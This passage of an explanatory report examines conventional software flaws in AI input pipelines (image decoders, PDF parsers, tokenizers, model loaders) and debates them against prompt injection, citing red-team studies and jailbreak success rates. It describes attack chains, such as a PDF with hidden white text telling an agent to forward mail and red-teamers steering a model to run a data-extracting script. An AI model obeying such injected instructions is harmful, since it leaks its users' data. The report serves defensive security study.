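# Conventional software flaws in AI input pipelines: image decoders, document parsers, tokenizers and model files

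## What happens to a file before the model sees it

An AI model takes numbers as input, so it cannot open a PDF or a photograph itself. Ordinary software has to fetch the file, identify its format, unpack it and convert the contents into numbers. Other ordinary software must first load the model from disk. Much of this code is older than the models. Programmers wrote the common image and video libraries for websites and desktop programs, and AI developers later adopted them.

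This code has bugs, and attackers can exploit some of them. A conventional flaw is a defect in ordinary program code that exists whatever the model does, such as a missing length check. Model behaviour is what a trained model outputs or does in response to its input, including when the input misleads it. Both matter most for agents, which are models that can act through connected tools, files or accounts, because agents read files that strangers wrote and then act on their owners' behalf. People who work on AI security disagree about how much of the danger from agents comes from conventional flaws and how much from model behaviour.

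Concern about this software predates chatbots. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three popular frameworks for building neural networks. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code, and Caffe depended on 137 outside packages. The researchers found dozens of flaws. The fifteen that received public identifiers were all in libraries the frameworks relied on, including eleven in OpenCV, a computer vision library. The researchers argued that hostile data could enter through the input, the training data or the model file. Training happens long before anyone uses an agent, but a running system's software processes both inputs and model files, by separate routes.

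### From a link to an array of numbers

Suppose someone asks an agent to compare a photograph on a website with the description in a PDF. The request goes to an inference server, the program that loads a model and handles requests to it. The two files and the text of the question then pass through several pieces of software, much of it written in C or C++ even where the developer works only in Python.

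| Step | Software that usually does the work | Language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch the file | Inference server or agent framework | Python |
| Decode a picture | Pillow | Python on top of C |
| | OpenCV, libheif | C++ |
| Decode video | FFmpeg | C |
| Read a PDF | pypdf | Python |
| | PDFium, Poppler, MuPDF | C++ or C |
| Resize and split a picture | Image processor | Python calling C++ or GPU code |
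| Split text into units | SentencePiece | C++ |
| | Hugging Face Tokenizers | Rust |
| Load the model | PyTorch | Python on top of C++ |
| | llama.cpp | C++ |

The first step is fetching the file. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, accepts pictures, sound and video through a web link, a "data" link that contains the file's bytes, or a link to a file on the server's own disk. For a web link, the server downloads the file, which can allow server-side request forgery. In this flaw, an attacker makes a server send a network request to an address the attacker chose, often one inside a private network that the attacker could not otherwise reach. The developers' guide, vLLM's *Security*, lists internal services and cloud providers' metadata services as likely targets. It recommends restricting downloads to a list of permitted domains and turning off redirects, because a permitted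 site could otherwise forward the request elsewhere.

Request forgery can also happen later, when the service unpacks the file. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing AI service that Microsoft's testers attacked. An outdated copy of FFmpeg, the usual library for unpacking video and sound, let an uploaded video trigger requests to internal resources. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an environment without network access.

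Links to files on disk have a related problem called path traversal, in which a file path supplied from outside leads the program out of its intended folder, typically through parts of the path that mean "go up one folder". vLLM finds the actual location a path leads to and refuses the path unless that location is inside a folder the operator has named. If the operator hasn't named a folder, the server refuses all local files. By contrast, it allows web links to any domain unless the operator sets a list of permitted domains.

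An input can also cause resource exhaustion by making a program use up memory, processor time, disk or bandwidth until it can no longer serve other users. vLLM stops a download at 256 MB by default, but a small compressed file can still expand to gigabytes when software unpacks it. The server therefore also limits decoded images to 178,956,970 pixels, which it checks before allocating memory for the pixels, and decoded audio to 600 seconds. The most extreme expansion in the guide involves sparse arrays, which are stored without their zeros and can grow from a few hundred bytes to hundreds of gigabytes.

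Once the software has the bytes, it has to identify their format. For images, vLLM uses Pillow, the standard Python image library. According to Pillow's *Image file formats*, the library can read more than 30 formats and identifies them by a file's contents, not its name. A file whose name ends in ".png" may therefore go to the TIFF or JPEG 2000 parser (a parser is code that reads a file or message and works out its structure), so checking file names alone doesn't limit which parsers can run. Pillow's *Security*, a guide for developers whose programs open images from strangers, recommends passing the library an explicit list of accepted formats.

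Next, a decoder, which is a type of parser, turns the compressed media into raw pixels or sound. Any model that handles images needs one. *Rocks, Pebbles and Sand* (2026) describes how software first turns images into pixels and videos into frames, and an encoder then turns those into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content in the form the language model uses. *The multimodal pipeline*, the documentation of another inference server, gives the same order: resolving the link to pixels, resizing, adjusting the colour values and encoding.

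Pillow is a Python library that lets developers open a picture with one line of code, but it is built on about 87 C source files and a collection of outside C libraries. Pillow's *Building from source* lists libjpeg for JPEG, libtiff for compressed TIFF, libwebp for WebP, OpenJPEG for JPEG 2000, and libavif, which wraps other decoders, for AVIF. For some files in the older EPS format, Pillow starts a separate program, Ghostscript. The HEIC photographs that iPhones take usually need libheif, which developers add separately. Each of these has its own maintainers and release schedule, and a flaw in any one of them affects every product that includes it. In a survey of machine learning projects on GitHub, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) traced vulnerabilities to 227 dependencies. Pillow stood out among them, with eleven affected projects.

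Nobody is likely to rewrite all this in Python, because it would be far too slow. *Enabling Disaggregated Multi-Stage MLLM Inference via GPU-Internal Scheduling and Resource Sharing* (2025) reports that video decoding is often already the largest part of the wait for an answer. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) reports that splitting each video's frames among several parallel decoders cut the processing time for a one-hour video from 156 seconds to 23. The team also ran Pillow in several processes at once and moved image resizing onto the graphics processor.

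The choice of language matters because languages differ in whether they check memory access. If a Python program asks for the eleventh item of a ten-item list, Python raises an error. C does not check by default, so the program reads or writes whatever lies next in memory. A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory outside the intended area, or memory it has already released. In an out-of-bounds read, the program reads past the end of a buffer (a block of memory reserved for some data) and may pick up bytes from another user's request. In an out-of-bounds write, it overwrites the bytes there. In a use-after-free, the program releases a block of memory but keeps using the old address after the block has been reused for other data.

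A PDF can hold text, fonts, compressed pictures and even scripts, so one document may exercise a font parser and several image decoders before anything reaches the model. Some agents extract the text, while others use a PDF library to draw each page as a picture, which is then processed like any other image. Word and Excel files are ZIP archives full of XML, a text format for structured data. An XML document can define a placeholder whose contents come from somewhere else, such as a file on disk or a web address. If a parser fills in such placeholders in a document from an untrusted source, it may copy a private file from the server into the extracted text or send a request into the internal network. This flaw is known as XML external entities, and developers prevent it by switching the feature off. Unpacking the archive again creates a risk of path traversal, because the name of each file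 inside may contain a path.

In the last steps before the model, an image processor resizes the picture and cuts it into small square patches for the encoder, and a tokenizer splits text into the numbered units the model takes as input. *TimelyLLM* (2024) measured where a server spends its time when answering a text request and found that generating the answer took more than 99% of it for both models tested. (Engineers also call that stage "decoding", but it is unrelated to unpacking media.) Tokenization takes up very little of the measured time, yet every text request passes through it. A conventional flaw in any step up to this point can be triggered before the model receives any input.

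### Loading the model

The other route starts when a developer downloads a model file from a public hub such as Hugging Face. A model file is the file or folder that holds a model's weights, vocabulary and settings. The inference server reads it at startup, which happens far less often than a request. The operator, rather than a stranger, chooses the file, though a stranger may well have created it.

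Reading a saved model can involve deserialization, the rebuilding of program objects from stored bytes. This is unsafe when the bytes can specify code to run, because whoever wrote the file can then control what the program does when it opens the file. Python's built-in format for storing objects, pickle, allows this by design, so an attack doesn't require a bug. For years PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks, saved its models as pickles.

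Newer formats hold only data, which removes that danger, but a parser, usually written in C++, still has to read them. *AI Security at Scale*, a conference talk by Keys on memory safety in inference software, traces how numbers in a model file (offsets, shapes, block sizes) become memory allocations, loop limits and addresses in C++ and GPU code. A loader can accept a file because each field is valid by itself, without checking whether the fields are consistent with each other. For example, one field may give the length of a table and another a position in it. Both numbers can look reasonable even when the position is past the end of the table.

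The two routes overlap. vLLM can accept embeddings precomputed by a client, and it opens them with the same PyTorch function that loads saved models. That function, which many developers associate with files they chose themselves, then reads bytes from whoever sent the request. vLLM's developers restrict the function to plain data and add a check against arrays built to cause out-of-bounds writes. An attacker could also get in through the server's cache folders, because vLLM loads cached files without verifying that they are unaltered, and some of the formats can run code. The guide therefore tells operators to protect those folders as carefully as the installation itself.

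### A number too large for its counter

Many memory-safety flaws begin as arithmetic mistakes. One such mistake, integer overflow, occurs when a calculation produces a whole number too large for the space the program has set aside for it. MITRE's *CWE-190*, the standard reference entry on integer overflow, explains that the number may then wrap around to a small or negative value. Its first example is image-processing code that reserves memory for a table of pictures.

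Take an imaginary decoder that stores sizes in 32 bits. The largest number that fits is 4,294,967,295, and the next one up wraps to zero. A picture arrives whose header gives a width of 65,536 pixels and a height of 16,385, and each pixel needs 4 bytes:

65,536 × 16,385 × 4 = 4,295,229,440 bytes

4,295,229,440 − 4,294,967,296 = 262,144 bytes

The decoder needs about 4.3 billion bytes but records the size as 262,144 bytes (256 KB). It requests the smaller amount from the operating system, and the request succeeds because 256 KB is so little memory. The resulting buffer holds exactly one row of the picture. The decoder fills that row correctly, then starts writing the remaining 16,384 rows past the end of the buffer.

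Most often the program crashes. But if the overwritten memory controls what the program does next, an attacker who arranges the bytes carefully can achieve remote code execution, which means running code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Operating systems make this harder with address randomisation, which puts a program's code and data at different places in memory each time the program starts, so the attacker does not know where to find them. An out-of-bounds read can weaken this defence by leaking information, since a single address may let the attacker calculate the location of everything loaded alongside it. An attacker may therefore want one flaw that lets them read memory and another that lets them write to it.

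The check that prevents the overflow has to come before the multiplication. Division does the job, because dividing cannot overflow here:

```
LIMIT = 4,294,967,295
if width = 0 or height = 0:       reject
if width > LIMIT / 4:             reject
if height > LIMIT / (4 × width):  reject
```

For the picture above, 4 × width is 262,144, and dividing the limit by that gives 16,383, rounded down. The height is 16,385, so the decoder rejects the file. A decoder can also multiply in 64 bits, where the product fits, and compare the result with a sensible maximum. Xiao and colleagues reproduce a patch in which OpenCV's developers did this and also set separate limits on width and height. vLLM's pixel limit would also stop this picture, which has about six times the permitted number of pixels.

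The check takes only a few lines of code, yet the mistake keeps turning up, partly because the check is needed everywhere a number from a file becomes a size, and a large decoder has many such places. MITRE lists a case in which the programmer did write an overflow check, but the compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, removed or altered it while optimising. MITRE also lists an overflow in a carefully written mail program. Experts thought it unrealistic to exploit in 2005, but by 2020 changes in technology had made it easier.

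### Breaking the program or misleading the model

Prompt injection is text or other content that a model reads as data but follows as instructions. It can arrive in the same file as an attack on a parser. For example, a PDF might contain a malformed font and, on its last page, an instruction in white text for the agent to forward its owner's mail. The font corrupts memory in a vulnerable PDF library even if the model never reads the document. The white text doesn't need a software flaw to work, but it does harm only if the model follows it.

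*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of how AI software on personal computers leaks users' prompts, draws the same boundary, describing attacks that "do not require the model to follow malicious instructions". Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish existing risks, which usually belong to the system around the model, from new ones, which usually belong to the model. They add that a traditional vulnerability is usually reproducible and explainable, and its severity is fairly easy to judge, whereas testers may not know why a prompt drew a harmful response from a model or how often it will do so. Developers can fix a missing length check, but Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that anyone who gives a language model untrusted input has to assume it may output anything.

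An attacker can combine prompt injection with a conventional software flaw, using the first to reach the second. vLLM includes an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written code in a container that has network access by default. The guide warns that prompt injection may influence this code, which may then reach vulnerable internal services.

### CVE, CWE and CVSS

Developers and security firms announce conventional flaws in advisories, which are public notices that name the affected versions and the fix. Nearly all advisories use three abbreviations. A CVE number identifies one particular flaw. A CWE number identifies the type of mistake, using a catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. For example, CWE-190 is integer overflow. CVSS is a system for scoring severity from 0 to 10.

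GitLab's entry for CVE-2025-6242, a request-forgery flaw in vLLM, shows all three. It lists two types of weakness, CWE-918 (request forgery) and CWE-601 (redirection to an untrusted site), and a score of 7.1, which counts as high. The flaw affects versions from 0.5.0 onward and was fixed in 0.11.0. A string of codes beside the score records the reasons for it: an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and needs only low privileges, but the attack is complicated.

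In current versions of CVSS, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and those from 9.0 are critical. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database, which the US government runs, scores only a flaw's built-in characteristics. It leaves readers to apply the optional parts of CVSS, which cover how the threat changes over time and the circumstances of a particular organisation. When a vendor discloses no details, the database's staff assume the worst and assign a 10.0, so the highest score sometimes reflects only a lack of information.

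A flaw in an image decoder also gets the same score whether ten servers or ten million use the decoder, and whether or not they accept pictures from strangers. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* describes serving software that rejects every request containing media unless the operator enabled media at startup, and that accepts video in only two formats. When media is disabled, a critical flaw in that machine's video decoder keeps its score, even though videos sent in requests never reach the decoder.

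## Three views of where the risk lies

Specialists in AI security hold three views of where most of the risk from agents lies, and CVSS scores don't show which is right. Some put conventional flaws first, because these take effect before the model and its safeguards do. Others put model behaviour first, because developers can't patch a model's openness to instructions the way they can patch a bug. A third group says that the two can't be counted separately, because ordinary code acts on model output and agents open hostile files on their own.

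The three views overlap. Microsoft's testers are the best-known advocates for taking conventional flaws seriously, but their work also contains good evidence for the other two.

### Conventional flaws come first

AI companies train models to ignore hostile instructions and run programs called classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Both defences depend on what an input means, but a malformed image can corrupt memory in a decoder before either defence receives the decoded image. An attacker who takes over the inference server this way may be able to read other users' prompts, replace the model's answers or use any passwords stored on the server, all without having to manipulate the model.

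The argument dates from 2017, when most research on attacking machine learning dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a correctly written program gives the wrong answer. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in the programs instead, and concluded that these allow "strictly more powerful attacks". Unlike an adversarial example, which changes only the attacker's own input, memory corruption can change data that came from other people. Attackers also have to fit an adversarial example to what the model has learned, which they need not do to exploit a bug.

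The team's experiment with the OpenCV vision library shows how a bug can have the same effect as an adversarial example. They used a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. Because a fuzzer detects crashes rather than wrong answers, they changed the program to crash whenever it failed to find a face. After 10.1 million variations on one portrait, the fuzzer had produced a picture that Google Photos displayed correctly but in which OpenCV found no face. The fault was in OpenCV's code for reading JPEG files, which had garbled the picture before it reached the face detector.

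They demonstrated the effect on other people's data with Malheur, a program that sorts malicious software into families. A corrupted archive could overwrite the numbers describing other files and change how Malheur grouped them. They ran this test with address randomisation switched off, so a real attacker would probably have needed a second flaw.

Later that year Xiao and colleagues went beyond causing wrong answers and used a malformed picture to gain remote control of a computer running a sample image classifier built on Caffe. Most of the flaws they found were less serious, and crashed the program, trapped it in an endless loop or used up its memory. They also noticed that a framework and an ordinary image viewer sometimes read the same file differently, so a person checking training pictures by eye could approve a different image from the one the framework loaded. They end their paper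 by asking researchers "to not forget conventional threats".

Researchers are still finding such flaws. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities from CVE records and five open-source tools, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and OpenCV, and found that the nature of deep learning systems makes flaws harder to detect and fix. Xiao and colleagues had already encountered one reason for this. Fuzzers look for inputs that make a program take a new path through its code, but nearly every picture takes the same path through a neural network, so the fuzzer gets little guidance once the program has read the picture.

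Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses, applied this argument to language models in 2024. In the abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a talk at Microsoft's BlueHat India security conference, the team wrote that prompt injection gets all the attention but traditional security failures are "still top billing". One of its examples was login credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product.

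The team's January 2025 paper is more measured. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones, and they complain that many discussions of AI security overlook the existing ones. Among these they list outdated dependencies, poor error handling, unchecked input and output, credentials in source code and badly encrypted network traffic. The outdated FFmpeg library in a video service was one such case. In another, outside researchers worked out the content of encrypted chatbot answers from the lengths of the pieces the service sent. Changing the model's training would not have closed that leak, because the fault was in how the service transmitted the text.

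To "amplify" a flaw here means to increase what an attacker can gain from it without changing the flaw itself. A flaw in an image decoder was already a problem on a photo website. If the same decoder runs inside an agent with access to someone's mail and files, the attacker may get much more from it. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the general point that agents have higher privileges and more tools than earlier systems, which gives an attacker more ways in and more to gain.

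Critics can fairly object that none of this ranks the risks. By October 2024 the Microsoft team had run more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, but its paper does not report how many found conventional flaws and how many found model failures. Only one of its five case studies, the one on FFmpeg, concerns a conventional flaw. The others cover a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions), an automated scam, a chatbot's replies to a distressed user and gender bias in generated pictures. A malformed file also works only if the target runs a vulnerable version of the right library, whereas a prompt injection needs only text that the model will read.

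The reply is that a fix protects nobody until someone installs it. A secure version of FFmpeg already existed when Microsoft's testers found the old one in a working AI product. Stevens and colleagues had trouble getting some flaws fixed at all. Developers marked many of the bugs that led only to wrong answers as ones they would not fix, and none of those bugs received a CVE number. It was sometimes unclear who should act, such as whether Malheur's maintainers were responsible for a flaw in an archive library they had merely included. This is good evidence that conventional flaws survive in AI products for avoidable reasons, but it doesn't establish that they do more harm than prompt injection.

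### Model behaviour comes first

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises British organisations on computer security, states the opposite view most clearly. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, warned security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against likening the two attacks, a comparison many of them find natural.

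Programs use a language called SQL to send requests to a database. Suppose a website has a search box and builds its request by pasting the visitor's words into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change what the request does, and perhaps read or alter the whole database. This is called SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents it by sending the fixed request and the visitor's words to the database separately. The database treats the words only as something to look up, so it can't run them.

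The fix works because a database handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. David C says the same of buffer overflows, the out-of-bounds writes behind many attacks on decoders. For example, some ARM processors can tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the separation in hardware.

A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one sequence of tokens (the numbered units that a tokenizer produces), and it predicts the next token from all of them. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruitment system's model to approve them. Developers can train a model to prioritize some parts of the sequence, or mark the untrusted part, but in his view they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore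 thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they should assume the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. The worst outcome is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He also passes on a simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose material it is reading. For example, an agent would lose access to sensitive tools while reading mail from strangers.

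Bullwinkel and colleagues take the other side but support much of this reasoning. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Training can make that prompt harder to find, but it can't guarantee that none exists.

Practitioners also rank prompt injection first. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, drew on hundreds of AI security experts for the latest edition of its list for language-model applications (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection remains first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. The supply chain category, which would usually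 cover a flawed library or model file, is fourth. Improper output handling, where a program uses a model's output without checking it, is tenth.

Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes determined about 75% of the ranking and incident data about 25%. The data came from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says teams work hard to defend against prompt injection, so fewer clean examples reach the public databases. That may be true, but there would also be few incidents if the danger were small. OWASP's explanation would be more convincing with evidence from teams that didn't defend themselves.

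AI companies have measured the problem more directly by attacking their own models and publishing the success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and later covered Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results for Opus 5.

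| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 129 browser environments, attacker adapts | 31.5% without safeguards |
| | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
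| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The same model can be safe in one setting and easy to hijack in another, as Opus 4.6 was. The number of attempts matters too, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

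1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ ≈ 86%

The measured figure was still lower than that after 200 attempts. Evidently, attacks succeed early in some scenarios and keep failing in others no matter how often the attacker tries.

OpenAI publishes much less. VentureBeat found one figure for GPT-5.5, a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. The score covers known attacks in one setting, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's results against an attacker who adapts. The drop is still notable because a patched length check normally stays patched in the next version, while a newly trained model can be easier to mislead than the one it replaces.

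The fall to zero in the browser tests is the strongest evidence against putting model behaviour first. If training can stop these attacks in practice, the lack of a theoretical guarantee may not matter much. Anthropic says that in its tests of agents' safety, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browsing. Bullwinkel and colleagues had predicted this kind of progress. They expect prompt injections to become like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, which still exist but are now largely contained by layers of defence.

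People who put model behaviour first reply that zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out a real rate above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. They add that real attackers look for situations the testers left out. In the Gray Swan test, which an outside security firm runs, attacks still succeeded in 2% of cases. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the 1% success rate in an earlier Anthropic result as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved.

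Safeguards outside the model also account for some of the improvement. In Anthropic's tests of its browser agent, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% once Anthropic added its improved safeguards. For Sonnet 4.5, the same safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 1.9%. Another company's agent built on the same model without those safeguards would not get all of that protection. All these numbers also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 5, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a November system card that again has a section on prompt injection.

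The disagreement with Microsoft is about what made buffer overflows manageable. One explanation is that defences accumulated gradually, each making attacks harder. In that case the same could happen with prompt injection, and the 2026 figures suggest that it has begun. The other explanation is that computers can tell code from data, an ability language models lack. The test results can't settle which is right, because attack success rates could fall under either explanation. The two differ on whether determined attackers will keep finding new ways through.

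### The two cannot be counted apart

Many attacks on agents exploit both the model and the software around it, so they don't fit the assumption in both positions that an attack belongs to one or the other. In one Microsoft operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the testers used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of a product's internal functions. They then used prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. The attack needed a model that followed a stranger's instructions and a program that ran what the model wrote.

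The systematic study *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as a software flaw that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. It defines an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability as a flaw in software built around language models that an attacker can exploit without going through a model.

Two of their examples show the difference. In Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, an attacker could induce the model to write a malicious expression into a query plan, which the program then evaluated as code. The expression would not have reached that point without the model. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a hostile model file could run code while the library was loading it. This is an ecosystem flaw because the code runs before the model produces any text.

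To build their collection, LiLCVE, the researchers started with 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, which pays people for reporting flaws in AI software. They searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in those components and had 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five security researchers then labelled each one independently, tracing the route from the attacker's input to the point of damage, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 2,772 of the flaws to be unrelated to language models. The remaining 116 consisted of 75 ecosystem flaws and 41 with a model in the loop.

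The 41 flaws differ in what the surrounding program does with the model's output:

| What happens to the model's output | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| The program runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 |
| The program sends it to a database as a query | 7 |
| It selects a tool or supplies the tool's settings | 7 |
| The program displays it as a web page or other formatted content | 4 |
| The program parses it or passes it to another function | 3 |

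One of the examples is a flaw in vLLM's parser for tool calls. A decoder reads an untrusted file before the model does, whereas this parser reads the model's output, which may reflect untrusted input.

Ma and colleagues found that the ecosystem flaws resemble those in ordinary software, with path traversal, request forgery and resource exhaustion prominent among them. Of the 41 flaws with a model in the loop, 27 (65.9%) were injection or code-execution weaknesses. Twenty-one (51.2%) were rated critical, a larger share than in any other group they examined. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with how these programs work, since a program that runs whatever a model writes gives a great deal of power to anyone who can influence the model.

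The study also complicates the claim that model behaviour can't be repaired. Developers fixed all 41 flaws in ordinary code. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, a model could write a database query that created files on the server. Ma and colleagues asked AI coding agents to repair such flaws, and in this case an agent blocked a list of dangerous words. Its patch also rejected harmless queries that contained one of them. LlamaIndex's developers instead used the database's permission system to forbid the dangerous action, however the model phrased the request. An attacker could still mislead the model as easily as before, but could no longer create files that way. This fix is close to the safeguards David C recommends, which don't depend on a language model.

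Flaws with a model in the loop are harder to repair than most. The researchers paired five coding agents with four models and counted a patch as successful only if it blocked the attack and left the program's normal functions working. On average, the agents fixed 25.8% of these flaws, a rate 10.8 percentage points lower than for ecosystem flaws. The developers' own patches were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 for ecosystem flaws. Many of the agents' patches blocked one path of attack but left another open. In a chat program that displayed web content written by a model, for instance, an agent sanitized most messages but missed those displayed through a different path.

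Ma and colleagues counted the two kinds of risk separately, which is an obvious objection to the claim that this can't be done. Five people sorted thousands of records by whether the attack would work without the model. Only 41 of 2,888 vulnerabilities (1.4%) needed a model, as did 11 of 1,229 in an older collection that the researchers checked. These results appear to support those who put conventional flaws first.

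But vulnerability databases count only defects in programs. If an injected instruction leads an agent to forward private mail with a tool that works as designed, there may be no defect to receive a CVE number. The databases will leave out many attacks of this kind, so their counts can't show that such attacks are rare.

The totals also depend on definitions. The BlueHat abstract gives "code execution via jailbreak" in a code-running tool as an example of a traditional security failure, but by Ma and colleagues' definition, a flaw that an attacker can reach only by jailbreaking the model has a model in the loop. The same abstract mentions a simple jailbreak that could have deleted tables from a live database with Copilot switched on. One analyst might attribute this flaw to the model following the instruction, another might attribute it to the developers letting a chatbot delete tables, and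 both would be correct.

Files that agents open on their own are harder still to classify. An agent might follow a link in an email, download a PDF and open it with a vulnerable library. The library's advisory would describe a conventional memory-safety flaw, since the file would do the same damage if a person opened it. But the file reached the library because a model, not a person, decided to follow the link, perhaps because of instructions in the email. This case would fall on the conventional side in a count of flaws, but on the model's side in a count of the decisions that led to the damage.

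Ma and colleagues' test works for sorting known software flaws by whether exploiting them requires a model. It can't divide up the total risk from agents, because some attacks need failures in both the software and the model, and others never enter the databases. When an attack needs both failures, a developer can stop it by preventing whichever one is easier or more reliable to prevent.

### Four points of disagreement

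The views part on four questions of fact, and evidence on any of them could move a reasonable person from one camp to another.

The first is reach, meaning whether hostile input gets to the flawed code. A flaw in a model loader, for example, matters only when someone loads a file from a source they shouldn't trust. Text that misleads a model can get in wherever the model reads outside material, which many agents do most of the time. But the more often agents choose their own files and web pages, the less an operator can predict which parsers a stranger's file will reach.

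People also disagree about what an attacker gains by succeeding. Taking over a decoder may expose everything on the server, including other users' data, or it may get the attacker no further than a sandbox with no network connection and nothing worth stealing. Misleading a model lets the attacker do whatever the agent's tools allow. Which is worse depends on how the developer has set up the system. For example, prompt injection is the greater risk for an agent that has access to a company's payments and a well-isolated decoder, while the decoder is the greater risk for a chatbot that has no tools but decodes images on a shared server.

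So few attacks are on record that each side can interpret them as support for its own view. Reports of what attackers used against working systems would be better evidence than OWASP's vote or a count of bugs.

The strongest disagreement is about repair. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely, whereas a developer can fix a missing length check in an afternoon. But a decoder with one such mistake may contain dozens more that nobody has found. If researchers and attackers find these mistakes faster than maintainers can fix them, operators will have to contain conventional flaws permanently too, and the main reason for treating model behaviour as a special case becomes much weaker.

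## Image and video decoders

It is easier to check whether hostile input can reach flawed code in image and video decoders than in most of the software around a model, because it is usually clear whether a service accepts such files from strangers, and many AI services do. It is harder to determine which decoder opens a given file, how old that decoder is, and whether the operator's settings let the file reach it. In 2026 researchers investigated these questions for several large products and found flawed decoders that outsiders could reach. Most of those products were ordinary web software, however, and the worst of the year's decoder flaws in vLLM affected only servers set up for video.

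### Why media formats are hard to decode safely

iPhones save photographs as HEIC, a variety of the HEIF format. A HEIC file is a container that can hold several pictures, a transparency layer, masks, and instructions for combining them. Many websites use a related format, AVIF, and servers often open both kinds of file with the libheif library. In January 2026 the CERT Coordination Center warned in *Libheif uncompressed codec lacks bounds check leading to application crash* (2026) that a malicious image could crash libheif, because its code for uncompressed pictures did not check that its reads and writes stayed within bounds.

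A decoder for such a container has to determine how the parts fit together, pass each one to a codec (the code for one method of compression), and combine the results. Two valid parts can still have mismatched sizes or numbers of bits per pixel, and the programmer has to anticipate every such mismatch.

The file also declares its own sizes. A decoder has to reserve memory before it unpacks anything, so it relies on these numbers, which come from whoever made the file. Intruder's *CVE-2026-32741* (2026) describes a flaw in libheif, which reserved memory according to the picture's declared dimensions but then copied in as many bytes as another part of the file specified. The code never compared the two, so a file could make libheif write past the end of the buffer. This overflow involved no faulty arithmetic, unlike the one in the imaginary decoder described earlier.

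Media libraries also keep decoders for formats that few people send. JPEG 2000 never replaced ordinary JPEG on the web, but cinemas and archives use it, so Pillow and FFmpeg still read it. An operator may therefore be running a JPEG 2000 decoder without realizing it. The sender of a file determines which decoder runs by choosing the file's format.

Finally, libraries contain copies of other libraries. A developer who installs Pillow normally downloads a wheel, a ready-made Python package that includes compiled copies of several C libraries so the developer doesn't have to build them. When the operating system updates its own copy of one of those libraries, the copy inside the wheel doesn't change.

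### Old copies inside new products

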